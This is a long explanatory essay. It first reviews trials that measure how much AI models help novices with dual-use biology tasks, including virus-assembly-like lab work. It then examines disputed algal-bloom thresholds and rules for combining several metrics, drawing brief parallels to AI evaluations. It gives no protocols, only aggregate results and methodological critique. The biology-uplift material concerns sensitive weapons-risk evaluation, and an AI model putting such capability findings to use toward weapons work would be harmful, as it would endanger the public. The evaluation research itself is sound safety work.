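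Each of the human groups tested alongside Mythos Preview had only 6 to 12 people. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using that model's successor. The earlier group had four days to fit in the work instead of three, which may explain the difference, but chance could also produce a gap of that size.

### A trial in the laboratory

Someone with a good plan still needs the practical skill to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical work over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

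Participants had to work out for themselves how to do laboratory tasks such as growing cells and assembling DNA. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a virus that doesn't cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This result doesn't show uplift, but so few people succeeded that it isn't strong evidence against uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculated that, at the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

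Some results suggested that AI helped modestly. About 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have reduced the novices' chances of success or more than doubled them. The researchers added this analysis after the planned comparison had proved weak, so it deserves less confidence.

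A METR staff member helped to run the trial. METR (2026) reports that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions. Several lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat.

### A trial on written and computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when no laboratory work was involved. The researchers gave 57 novices biology problems from eight tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. For four of the tests, the researchers also had scores from experts who had used only the internet. Novices with AI did better than these experts on three of the four.

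The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for the odds of a correct answer, which rise faster than accuracy. An increase in accuracy from 5% to 17% is about 3.4-fold. Ten participants, who alternated between working with and without AI, answered all the written questions, so the evidence also rests on fewer people than the total suggests.

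AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the group without it scored 58% and the group with it scored 53%. The researchers had already given participants the key scientific paper, so no one needed a model to find it. Uplift depends on what people already have, so the same model could help a lot in one trial and not at all in another.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the novices used the models poorly, sometimes by trusting them too little. A trial of this kind therefore measures the users' skill as well as the model's.

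### The gap between written tests and laboratory work

The written tests alone would suggest far more uplift than the laboratory trial found. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions about practical virology problems, experts average about 22%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, and Anthropic reports 58% for the later Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on such questions in early 2025. Yet o3 was one of the models available in the laboratory trial, where novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it.

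Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The second is that novices may not use everything a model can do. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show people what to do with their hands.

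Practical skill doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Growing cells takes a lot of practical skill, yet more than half of the group without AI succeeded, far more than the researchers had expected. For DNA assembly, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. These were errors of knowledge that a better model might not make.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn against relying on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words, as a barrier to attacks. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The novices' unexpected success at growing cells in the trial partly supports this argument. But very few of them completed all three core tasks, and they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

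### Why trials go out of date

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR counted four new frontier models released during the trial. Participants could use new models from the three companies in the study as they came out, but Claude Opus 4.1 was released only four days before the trial ended. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released stronger models, and people had had more practice using them.

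A finding of little uplift goes out of date sooner than a finding of substantial uplift, because a stronger model is unlikely to be less helpful than the one before. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in its February 2026 report, which used the planning trial of Opus 4 as evidence about Opus 4.6 without repeating it. The company already required stronger safeguards for any model at least as capable as Opus 4, so it saved its expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. This approach can justify keeping safeguards in place, but it doesn't show how much the danger has grown. By mid-2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about such attackers.

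METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the written tests, which developers can repeat for every model. Between trials, a company might release a model and strengthen its safeguards if a later trial found a problem. That wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

### Why no trial measures catastrophe

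Researchers can't ethically ask participants to make a real weapon. Anthropic notes that it has to test related skills instead, and that it is hard to tell from the results how much a model would help someone with a complex, months-long project. Anthropic also doesn't know how skilled or persistent real attackers would be. Hong and colleagues separated the work into individual tasks, so completing every task would not have shown that a participant could carry out a whole project alone.

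Catastrophes are also too rare for a trial to detect. Suppose one novice in 10,000 could carry out an attack without AI, and two in 10,000 could with a model's help. The risk would have doubled, but a trial with 77 people in each group would almost certainly record no successes in either.

Toxicologists can't poison people to find a safe dose either, but they can estimate one from mouse studies using conventional safety factors. AI researchers have no agreed way to convert an uplift of 1.4 or 2.5 into a probability of disaster, or even to decide how much uplift is too much. Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 was the company's own judgement about a single planning exercise.

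## Why bloom thresholds disagree

Chlorophyll readings, cell counts and toxin tests can give very different results for the same water sample, and researchers with years of records from one lake can disagree about which summer was the worst. Some of these differences make sense because a shellfish inspector and a climate researcher need to know different things, but others are harder to defend.

### One survey, three answers

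In the summer of 2007 the EPA surveyed lakes across the United States. Loftin, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *Cyanotoxins in inland lakes of the United States*, compared the results from 1,161 lakes with the guidance for swimmers that WHO had issued in 1999. That guidance gave three thresholds for the risk from microcystins: one for the toxin itself, and two for proxies that are easier to measure. Loftin and Graham (2016), in *National HAB Occurrence*, a slide presentation on the survey, list the thresholds:

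| Metric | Moderate risk starts at | High risk starts at | Samples at moderate risk or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorophyll-a | 10 micrograms per litre | 50 micrograms per litre | 44% |
| Cyanobacteria | 20,000 cells per millilitre | 100,000 cells per millilitre | 27% |
| Microcystin | 10 micrograms per litre | 20 micrograms per litre | 1.1% |

The chlorophyll threshold flagged 40 times as many samples as the microcystin test did. Even if those included every sample with too much microcystin, 39 of every 40 warnings would have been false alarms for that toxin.

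Loftin and colleagues expected a mismatch, because all algae contain chlorophyll and not all cyanobacteria make microcystins. The cell-count and microcystin thresholds also match only if each cell carries a lot of toxin. At 20,000 cells per millilitre, or 20 million per litre, every cell would have to carry 0.5 picograms for the water to reach 10 micrograms of microcystin per litre. Cyanobacteria that might produce microcystins were present in 95% of the samples, but only 32% had detectable microcystins. Half of those had less than 0.5 micrograms per litre, a twentieth of the threshold. By contrast, the median chlorophyll reading, 7.6 micrograms per litre, was about three-quarters of its threshold.

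Loftin and colleagues also report that all three metrics agreed completely in 27% of samples. That is surprisingly low, since the shares in the table imply that all three agreed on a low-risk rating in roughly 28% of samples or more.

The survey doesn't show that swimming was safe in the other 98.9% of cases. EPA's *Lakes presenting risk exposure harmful algal toxins* cautions that crews took the samples at particular times in a single summer, and that levels vary with place, season and weather. The crews also mixed water from the whole sunlit layer, which would dilute a thin scum at the surface. Besides microcystins, the survey found saxitoxins, which attack the nervous system, in 7.7% of samples and cylindrospermopsins in 4%. A more precise analysis of 27 samples found anatoxin-a in four. Chlorophyll clearly overstated the risk from microcystins, but it may have overstated the total risk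 to swimmers by less.

### The worst year on Lake Erie

Lake Erie is far better studied than most lakes, but Ho and Michalak (2015), in *Challenges in tracking harmful algal blooms*, found no unambiguous answers to basic questions about when its past blooms occurred, how far they spread and how intense they were. They traced the confusion to differences in the tracking method, the harm researchers had in mind, how directly the metric relates to that harm, the threshold, and when and where researchers sampled.

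Bertani, Steger and colleagues (2017) measured the disagreement in *Tracking cyanobacteria blooms*. They collected eight records of blooms in the western part of the lake between 2002 and 2013, some from boats and some from satellites, and converted them all to tonnes of chlorophyll. For most records, they took the highest 30-day average as the size of each year's bloom. They compared only relative sizes because the surveys covered different areas.

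Most of the records agree that the largest blooms came in 2011 and 2013. They disagree about the earlier years, as four of them show:

| Record | What it measures | Largest bloom before 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| University of Toledo, by boat | Volume of *Microcystis* | 2003 |
| NOAA, by satellite | Cyanobacteria near the surface | 2003 |
| Michigan Tech, by satellite | All dense chlorophyll, plus scum | 2004 |
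| EPA, by boat | Chlorophyll on one August cruise | 2006 |

NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather, also has a laboratory that has surveyed the lake by boat since 2008. The laboratory and the Toledo team covered areas of similar size near the mouth of the Maumee River, yet their yearly results had a correlation of only 0.43, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly in step. The laboratory measured chlorophyll near the surface, whereas the Toledo team towed a net through the full depth of the water to collect *Microcystis*. The surveys overlapped for only six years, so chance could have lowered the correlation. Records from very different instruments can agree well, as the Toledo survey and NOAA's satellite record had a correlation of 0.88 over twelve years.

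"Worst" can also mean different things. NOAA rates each summer's bloom on a severity index, which *Bloom index* describes as a measure of biomass over the peak 30 days. A score above 5 counts as potentially harmful, and a bloom's area is largely unrelated to its score. According to *Worst algal bloom on record for Lake Erie* (2015), the 2015 bloom scored 10.5, breaking the 2011 record of 10. But it drifted into the middle of the lake's central basin, so the coasts there suffered less than in 2011. The 2014 bloom, which made Toledo's tap water unsafe, scored lower than either. The worst year was 2015 by biomass, but probably 2011 for people on the central basin's shores and 2014 for people in Toledo.

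### Are the world's lakes getting worse?

In 2019 Ho, Michalak and Pahlevan published a study of global bloom trends in *Nature*. They used Landsat 5 satellite images from 1984 to 2013 to estimate the peak intensity of summer blooms in 71 large lakes in 33 countries, according to Carnegie Science's *Lakes worldwide are experiencing more-severe algal blooms*. Intensity rose in 68% of the lakes and fell by a statistically significant amount in only six. ClimateChangePost's *Phytoplankton blooms on lakes are increasing since the 1980s* adds that the rise was statistically significant in close to a third of the lakes.

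Chance alone would rarely produce 48 or more increases among 71 lakes. The probability is well under 1% if each lake was equally likely to show an increase or a decrease, independently of the others. The later dispute was about whether the satellite had measured algae at all.

Feng, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Concerns about phytoplankton bloom trends in global lakes*, objected that the study had relied on the water's brightness in a single near-infrared band. Mud is also bright in that band, so the method might mistake it for a bloom. SUSTech (2021), Feng's university in China, reports that the team found sediment plumes in images of at least 58 of the 71 lakes. The team also found that the software that separated water from land could mistake a very dense bloom for vegetation and discard it, so the method might miss the worst blooms.

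Another objection was that clear images were infrequent. Landsat 5 passed over a given place every 16 days, which allowed about six images in a three-month summer, and clouds spoiled some of them. A short bloom could come and go between two clear images. The highest of several readings also tends to rise with the number of readings, so blooms could appear worse over a run of less cloudy summers even if they hadn't changed.

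However, if the wind stirred up the same amount of mud every summer, the readings would be too high every year but wouldn't keep rising. Sediment could explain the result only if it had increased in many of the lakes. *Reply to: Concerns about phytoplankton bloom trends in global lakes* (2021) describes how the original team tested whether their method could mistake a trend in sediment or water plants for a trend in algae. They had compared the method's results with the published histories of seven lakes, checking both the direction and the timing of changes. This is the right kind of test, but seven lakes are only a tenth of the sample.

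A later study has settled part of the dispute. In *Global elevation of algal bloom frequency in large lakes*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues report that blooms became more frequent from 2003 to 2022. They used daily images, which largely removes the problem of long gaps. Feng, who led the challenge to the 2019 study, is a co-author, so both sides now report that blooms in large lakes are getting worse overall. But the new study measures how often blooms occur, not how intense they become, and half of its period falls after the earlier study ended, so it doesn't show that the 2019 results were right for any particular lake.

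### Different purposes

The most obvious reason thresholds differ is that people use them for different things. A shellfish farmer needs to know this week whether the mussels are safe, and a drinking-water plant needs today's reading to be right. European marine law works in six-year cycles, and *New tools and recommendations for a better management of harmful algal blooms* explains that a sea can have "good" status without being pristine, because the standard allows for natural variation and the lasting effects of past human activity. A researcher who studies trends needs decades of measurements made in the same way, but can tolerate a method that always reads a little high.

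Different purposes explain why 2011, 2014 and 2015 can each be called Lake Erie's worst year, but they explain little of the other disagreement. WHO intended all three of its thresholds to protect swimmers from the same toxin. Bertani and colleagues used all eight Lake Erie records to estimate the size of the same blooms. Feng and Ho wanted to know the same thing about the same lakes.

### Different waters

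Normal levels of algae vary widely between bodies of water. Kournopoulou and colleagues found average chlorophyll levels ranging from 0.05 micrograms per litre in open water near Crete to 4.7 in the Amvrakikos Gulf, almost a hundredfold difference within the eastern Mediterranean. On the scale they used for Greek coastal waters, an average above 2.21 is "bad". The median reading in the American lake survey was more than three times that. Single summer readings from lakes aren't directly comparable with annual averages from the sea, but the contrast shows how poorly a standard for one kind of water can fit another.

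Differences between lakes explain some of the pattern in the American survey. Loftin and Graham report that lakes rich in algae were more common east of the 100th meridian, which runs down the middle of the country, so a national chlorophyll cut-off will flag more lakes in the east. But these differences can't explain why different metrics gave different results for the same sample. Nor can they explain the disagreement over Lake Erie, since all the records come from one lake, or the dispute over global trends, since Ho's team compared each lake with its own past.

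A lake's history does not make its toxins safer. The same amount of microcystin is as dangerous to a child who swallows it in a lake that has always been green as in one that is usually clear. Local baselines are therefore a good reason to vary chlorophyll targets, but not toxin limits.

### Different instruments

Differences in instruments and sampling explain most of the disagreement over Lake Erie's earlier years and the core of the dispute over global trends. NOAA's satellite method detects cyanobacteria, whereas Michigan Tech's counts any water above 18°C with more than 20 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre as a bloom, whatever algae it contains. Michigan Tech's method can detect a surface scum but can't measure its chlorophyll, so Bertani and colleagues assumed a concentration of 200 micrograms per litre down to a depth of two metres. They call any such figure a rough approximation.

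Wind adds to the problem because it can mix algae down into the water, where satellites can't detect them. Bertani and colleagues built a statistical model from each of six records to find which conditions went with larger blooms, and the result for wind depended on the record. In the model built on NOAA's satellite record, strong winds over the previous eight days went with smaller blooms. In most of the others, including one built on Michigan Tech's satellite record, stronger wind went with larger blooms.

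The choice of record mattered much less for phosphorus. In all six models, more phosphorus from the Maumee River went with larger blooms, though the models differed on how much phosphorus a large bloom required. An official who only needs to know whether to reduce fertiliser runoff can get the same answer from any of them.

### Different costs of error

WHO's thresholds for chlorophyll and cell counts allow for an unusually toxic bloom, so they make sense for an authority that worries more about misses than false alarms. They are better suited to ordering a toxin test than to closing a beach, because an authority might accept 39 unnecessary tests to find one dangerous lake, but probably not 39 unnecessary closures.

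Limits for the toxin itself have also varied. *Across U.S., Eruptions of Toxic Algae Plague Lakes*, by the American campaign group EWG, lists Indiana, Ohio, Washington, Vermont and Virginia among the states that used 6 micrograms of microcystin per litre as the action level for recreational waters. In 2016 the EPA proposed a limit of 4 micrograms, which it doubled to 8 in its final advice in 2019. A lake with 7 micrograms per litre would have exceeded the states' level and the EPA's draft limit, but not the final one. The harm from a missed warning hadn't halved between 2016 and 2019, so a different view of that harm is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

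### Habit

Some differences persist because nobody has had a strong enough reason to change them. The EPA's April and August cruises on Lake Erie began in 1983, about a decade before large cyanobacterial blooms returned to the lake. Two visits a year can track slow changes in water quality, but they will often miss the peak of a bloom. In Bertani and colleagues' comparison, the EPA's August figures correlated with the other records at between 0.05 and 0.62. Still, the EPA has good reason to keep its old schedule, since an unbroken record is valuable for studying long-term change. The agency could add visits in July without giving up the one in August.

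Habit also affects which algae researchers look for. Zepernick and colleagues searched a database of scientific papers published since 1990 and found 235 on cyanobacterial blooms in Lake Erie but only 30 on diatom blooms. The winter diatoms can contain as much chlorophyll as the summer cyanobacteria, and their remains contribute to oxygen loss in the central basin the following summer. Zepernick and colleagues argue that these blooms should count as harmful, and note that other scientists have hesitated to say so. The lake's diatoms aren't known to produce toxins, so swimmers have good reason to ignore them, but they still matter for research on oxygen loss.

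### Which differences are justified

One way to test whether a difference serves a purpose is to imagine two authorities exchanging thresholds, and ask what would go wrong.

Scotland's shellfish inspectors and the scientists who study global bloom trends have no reason to use the same methods, because each group would do worse with the other's. If the inspectors relied on a satellite reading every 16 days that couldn't tell *Alexandrium* from a harmless alga, people might eat poisonous mussels. The trend researchers couldn't switch to weekly water samples because they would need them from 71 lakes going back to 1984, and those samples don't exist.

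The European chlorophyll targets for shallow and deep lakes also pass this test. If regulators swapped them, they would fail shallow lakes in good condition and approve deep lakes already losing their plants.

If Ohio adopted the EPA's limit of 8 micrograms of microcystin and the EPA adopted Ohio's 6, some lakes would gain a warning and others would lose one. Each limit would suit its new place as well as the old one did, because children in Ohio are as sensitive to the toxin as children elsewhere. There could still be good reasons for the difference. A state that tests its lakes only once a week might want a lower limit, since the toxin could rise between tests. A state might also put up a warning sign at 6 and close the beach at some higher level. But the state would need to explain its limit, because an unexplained difference only confuses swimmers.

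The gap between the EPA's limit and WHO's much higher one is a harder case. Careful agencies can disagree about safety factors, and better evidence could bring them closer together. The two agencies also assume different values for a child's weight and water intake. That would be justified if they were protecting children of different ages, but both limits cover children in general who play in lakes.

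Disagreements between instruments serve no purpose, but to resolve them researchers have to compare the instruments on the same day in the same place and find out why they differ. A committee can't resolve them by choosing one instrument as the standard. If officials chose Michigan Tech's satellite record, 2004 would officially become the worst year before 2008, but nobody would know any more about what had been in the water.

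### One standard or many

Forecasters have the strongest argument for a common standard. They test their models against past blooms, and the International Association for Great Lakes Research (2015) warns that predictions become less accurate when the records of those blooms disagree. It also notes that existing government guidelines don't suit every purpose. European law already requires numerical thresholds that give consistent and comparable results across countries. Without them, a government could improve its coast's official rating by choosing a looser definition.

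A single threshold would be wrong for most waters. A chlorophyll cut-off of 10 micrograms per litre flagged 44% of samples in the American lake survey, but it would find almost no blooms in polluted Greek gulfs. Kournopoulou and colleagues give typical seasonal peaks for 20 areas of the eastern Mediterranean, and all are below 10, even in gulfs rated "bad". Bernard and colleagues say a single satellite approach is very difficult because each place has its own causes and kinds of bloom.

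Zepernick and colleagues want clear numerical definitions but reject a universal cut-off. Under their definition, everyone would use the same formula, and each lake would have its own threshold, 5% above its long-term median. One group must also make up more than 55% of the algae. When they applied this to Lake Erie data from 2010 to 2019, they found 21 cases in which one group dominated, but only 10 in which the total also exceeded the threshold. A shared formula makes studies of lake ecology easier to compare. Like other relative methods, though, it could miss a lake that is full of toxic algae every summer.

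A common number makes most sense as a toxin limit, because the danger of a given dose doesn't depend on the lake. For the amount of algae, it is better to standardise how people measure and report it, so that others can apply their own thresholds. Zepernick and colleagues list ten things a researcher might report, including the stage of the bloom, its depth and the time of day, but accept that requiring all ten would be too much for programmes with little money.

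Reports also need the right units. The online abstract of Loftin and colleagues' survey gives toxin levels in milligrams per litre, while the slides give the same figures in micrograms. If the abstract were correct, the average sample with detectable microcystin would have been in WHO's "very high" risk category, which starts at 2,000 micrograms per litre.

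## Rules for combining several measures

Even careful measurements of a lake can disagree. When a lake manager has four readings that conflict, whether to put up a warning sign depends on the combination rule, which turns several metrics into one decision. With the same four tests, the manager can identify almost every dangerous lake under one rule and very few under another.

### Four rules

Most of the rules in use are versions of these four:

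- **Any one suffices:** declare a danger if at least one metric is over its threshold.
- **All are needed:** declare a danger only if every metric is over its threshold.
- **Average:** put the metrics on a common scale, average them, and compare the result with a single threshold.
- **Screen then confirm:** use a cheap metric everywhere, and run a more accurate test only where the cheap one is over its threshold.

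A manager can also choose something between "any one" and "all", such as two metrics out of four.

These names are easy to mix up because regulators often describe a rule in terms of safety. If a lake must pass every test to count as healthy, one failure is enough to declare a problem, so "all tests must pass" is an "any one suffices" rule for detecting danger.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a manager has k metrics, each with a probability s of flagging a dangerous lake (its detection rate) and a probability f of flagging a safe one (its false-alarm rate). Suppose also that the metrics are independent among dangerous lakes and among safe ones, so that within either group, a flag from one metric doesn't change the probability of a flag from another.

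Under the "any one" rule, the manager misses a dangerous lake only if all k metrics miss it, which has a probability of (1 − s)^k. The rates are therefore:

detection rate = 1 − (1 − s)^k

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Under the "all" rule, every metric has to flag the lake, so the detection rate is s^k and the false-alarm rate is f^k.

Take four fairly weak metrics, each with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The last two columns apply the rules to 1,000 lakes, of which 100 are dangerous:

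| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous lakes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One metric alone | 60% | 5% | 60 | 45 |
| Any one of four | 97% | 19% | 97 | 167 |
| Two of four | 82% | 1.4% | 82 | 13 |
| All four | 13% | Almost 0% | 13 | 0 |

The "any one" rule finds nearly all the dangerous lakes, but most of its warnings are false. The "all" rule produces almost no false alarms but misses 87 of the 100 dangerous lakes. The "two of four" rule finds more dangerous lakes than a single metric does, with fewer false alarms, because a safe lake quite often sets off one metric by chance but rarely sets off two.

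Screening then confirming has the same arithmetic as "all", because a lake has to fail both tests. But the manager can choose a very sensitive screen and leave the confirming test to remove the false alarms. Suppose the screen detects 95% of dangerous lakes but also flags 40% of safe ones, and the confirming test detects 95% and flags 2%. Together they detect about 90% of dangerous lakes, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. The manager runs the expensive confirming test on 455 lakes instead of 1,000. However, five dangerous lakes pass the screen, and the confirming test can't find them, however accurate it is.

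A screen can also be so loose that it saves little. In the American lake survey of 2007, a manager who used WHO's chlorophyll threshold for moderate risk as the screen would have sent about 510 of 1,161 samples for toxin tests and found at most 13 over the limit.

### When the metrics are not independent

The gain from extra metrics depends heavily on how independent they are. At the other extreme, suppose the four metrics are perfectly correlated, so that they always flag the same lakes. "Any one", "two of four" and "all" then give the same results as a single metric, with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

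Real metrics usually fall in between. If a technician takes all four readings from one bottle, and the bottle missed a patch of scum, all four will probably miss the bloom. Chlorophyll and biovolume also tend to rise together, since both reflect the amount of algae.

The "any one" rule performs worst when the metrics miss the same dangers but raise different false alarms. In the example, detection would stay at 60% while false alarms rose to 19%. Four instruments that all measure algae near the surface might behave this way. They would all miss a bloom on the lake bed, and each could raise false alarms through its own electrical faults. Whether AI evaluations share blind spots in this way is an empirical question.

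### What an average can hide

Suppose a manager expresses each reading as a percentage of its threshold and averages the results. Chlorophyll, biovolume and growth rate are each at 20%, but the toxin is at 300%. The average is 90%, so the lake passes with three times the permitted amount of toxin.

The advantage of averaging is that random errors partly cancel out, so if a danger raises all the metrics a little, the average may show it clearly even when no single reading is conclusive. The table below compares the rules in both situations, using the same four metrics and assuming that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The threshold for the average gives the same 19% false-alarm rate as the "any one" rule.

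| Rule | Detection if the danger raises all four metrics | Detection if the danger raises only one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 97% | 66% |
| Average | 99.8% | 52% |
| Two of four | 82% | 9% |

The average is slightly better when all the metrics rise together, and worse when only one does. The "two of four" rule, which looked good earlier, almost always misses a danger that only one metric can show, because one of the unaffected metrics would have to give a false alarm at the same time. A few *Alexandrium* cells in a nearly clear sea would present this problem to someone who also measured chlorophyll, biovolume and growth. A manager therefore needs to know whether the metrics all track the same hazard or each tracks a different one that the others miss.

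An AI company's overall rating can also hide differences between its scores on separate measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, but scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk. A framework that matched the best score any developer received on each criterion would have reached 54% overall. The overall score is useful for a quick comparison, but someone who wants to know whether a company has a particular safeguard needs the separate scores, which the paper also gives.

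### "One out, all out"

The best-known dispute about combining environmental metrics concerns the EU's Water Framework Directive of 2000. The directive requires governments to grade each lake, river and stretch of coast as high, good, moderate, poor or bad, and to restore any below good. Biologists assess several groups of living things, including phytoplankton, larger plants, invertebrates and fish. Under "one out, all out", which is an "any one suffices" rule, the group in the worst condition determines the grade for the whole lake.

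The directive only partly states this rule. *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes* (Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues, 2015) notes that the directive requires governments to use the lower of the biological result and the physical and chemical result, but that it does not specify how to combine results from different biological groups. Official guidance on the directive recommended using the worst of those results too.

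### The criticism

Borja and Rodriguez (2010), in *Problems associated with the `one-out, all-out' principle, when using multiple ecosystem components*, are among the rule's best-known critics. A later review, *Tales from a thousand and one ways to integrate marine ecosystem components* (Borja, Prins and colleagues, 2014), sets out the main objection. Every measurement contains some error, so the more groups biologists assess, the more likely it is that one of them will look bad by chance and lower a healthy lake's rating. Governments might then spend money on restoration that the lake doesn't need.

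Ellis (2007), in *Combining Multiple Quality Elements and Defining Spatial Rules for WFD Classification*, calculated this effect for a lake exactly on the border between good and moderate. If each measure has a 5% chance of wrongly failing the lake, and the errors are independent, the overall risk is 9.8% with two measures, 14.3% with three, 18.5% with four and 22.6% with five.

The problem is much larger under a separate EU directive on the sea, for which the European Commission chose 56 indicators. If each indicator had a 5% chance of a false alarm and all were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 94%. Borja and colleagues thought applying "one out, all out" to so many indicators would probably be unmanageable.

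Moe and colleagues tested the rule on ten lakes in the catchment of the river Wel in Poland. They had results for five groups: phytoplankton, algae growing on surfaces, larger plants, invertebrates and fish. They compared four ways of combining them:

1. Take the worst group.
2. Leave out the invertebrates, whose index they trusted least, and take the worst of the rest.
3. Average all five.
4. Average all five, but give the invertebrates a weight of 10% and each of the others 22.5%.

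Averaging gave a higher grade than "one out, all out" in nine of the ten lakes. The researchers then simulated 10,000 new sets of samples for each lake, adding random error, and counted how often the grade changed. The rules didn't differ significantly in total errors, but "one out, all out" more often graded a lake too low, while averaging more often graded it too high. The tendency of "one out, all out" to grade too low grew as the measurements became less certain.

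Nobody knew the true condition of the lakes, so the researchers treated the grade that each rule gave to the original data as correct for that rule. By this standard, a rule that called every lake "good" would make no errors. The simulations therefore show how much each rule's grades change when the measurements vary, but not which rule grades lakes correctly.

There is some evidence that the strict rule can be wrong as well as unstable. Moe and colleagues cite work on Estonia's two largest lakes, Peipsi and Võrtsjärv, which the rule graded as moderate although experts thought they should be graded as good. But experts can be wrong too, and two lakes are a small sample.

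### The defence

The strongest argument for "one out, all out" is that different groups of organisms often respond to different kinds of damage. A dam that blocks migrating fish may leave the phytoplankton healthy, and averaging the two scores would hide the damage to the fish. Despite their criticism, Moe and colleagues accept this point and warn that averages may fail to protect the most sensitive part of an ecosystem.

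Moe and colleagues saw this risk in one of the Polish lakes, Dąbrowa Mała, where the grades of the five groups ranged from high to poor. Invertebrates were one of two groups graded poor, and reducing their weight raised the lake's average grade from moderate to good. This corrected an error if the invertebrate index was unreliable, but if the index was right, the lake would lose its claim to restoration because researchers had discounted the group that most needed it. Moe and colleagues also warn that someone could manipulate the weights to get the grade they wanted.

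*Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters* (2013) helps to reconcile the two sides. Using simulated and real data, it found that "one out, all out" gave acceptable results when the groups responded to different pressures and the measurements were not too uncertain. Adding groups was especially problematic when they all responded to the same pressure. This fits the arithmetic above, since an extra measure of the same pressure may add false alarms without detecting much that the others miss.

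Borja and colleagues give similar advice. They recommend "one out, all out" where a legal limit applies, as with contaminants, or where there are different pressures. They consider averaging appropriate for indicators that are equally important or respond to the same pressure. They also describe a compromise, "two out, all out", which tolerates one failure but not two. This rule suits repeated measurements of one kind of problem, such as pollutants in both water and sediment, better than unrelated hazards.

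### How sure the regulator has to be

Much of the dispute is also about how much evidence it takes to fail a single measure. Ellis describes three approaches. A regulator can fail a lake unless the evidence clearly shows it is healthy, pass it unless the evidence clearly shows it is not, or take each reading at face value.

Ellis was reporting on a January 2007 meeting of British environment officials, who generally preferred to pass a lake when the evidence was uncertain. Most assessments assumed that a regulator needed at least 95% confidence to fail a lake, though the officials had not formally agreed on that figure. This standard is lenient enough that, in one of Ellis's examples, a site still counts as good despite 70% confidence that it is moderate or worse.

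The standard strongly affects how often lakes fail under "one out, all out". If a regulator takes readings at face value, each measure of a borderline lake has about a 50% chance of failing. With four independent measures, the lake would fail about 94% of the time, compared with about 19% under the 95% standard. A strict combination rule can therefore be fairly reasonable if each test is lenient, but very harsh otherwise. Lakes well above the border would fail much less often in either case.

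Regulators could reduce false alarms further by making each test more lenient as they add measures. To keep the overall risk at 5% with four independent measures, they would require 98.7% confidence before failing a lake on any one of them, because 0.987 to the fourth power is about 0.95. Tony Warn of the Environment Agency, the regulator for England and Wales at the time, objected that anyone could then protect a polluted lake by adding measures on which it was bound to look clean. Each addition would make it harder to fail the lake on the measure that showed the damage.

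If the manager in the earlier bell-curve example tightened the four metrics in this way, the chance that at least one of them would detect the danger would fall from 60% to about 37%. Ellis saw considerable merit in the simpler approach of choosing two or three measures carefully, applying the 95% standard to each, and accepting a 10–15% risk that a borderline lake is wrongly failed.

Participants at the meeting also considered pooling, which is similar to averaging but combines the strength of the evidence instead of the readings. The method converts each measure's confidence level into a score on the bell curve, adds the scores, and divides by the square root of the number of measures. In Ellis's example, four measures give 51%, 85%, 92% and 90% confidence that a lake is at least moderate. Pooling them gives 97% confidence, although no single measure reaches 95%.

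Pooling assumes that the measures provide independent evidence. If someone entered the same 90% result four times, the formula would give 99.5% without any new evidence. Pooling can also let good results outweigh a bad one. At Bassenthwaite Lake in north-west England, confidence that the lake was good or better was 55% under "one out, all out" and 99.9% with pooling, although some of the underlying data were estimates. The officials chose "one out, all out" because they thought the measures would almost always reflect at least partly different pressures.

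### The UK phytoplankton toolkit

The UK used an average for one part of its coastal assessments. The method appears in WFD-UKTAG's *Phytoplankton Multi-Metric Tool Kit* (2009), written by the advisory group that helped British regulators apply the directive. It measures how often blooms occur by calculating the share of samples that exceed each of these thresholds:

- chlorophyll above 10 micrograms per litre;
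- any single species or group, apart from *Phaeocystis*, above 250,000 cells per litre;
- all phytoplankton together above 1 million cells per litre in the south, or 10 million in the north;
- *Phaeocystis*, an alga that can cover beaches in foam, above 1 million cells per litre (in southern waters and some others in the southern North Sea).

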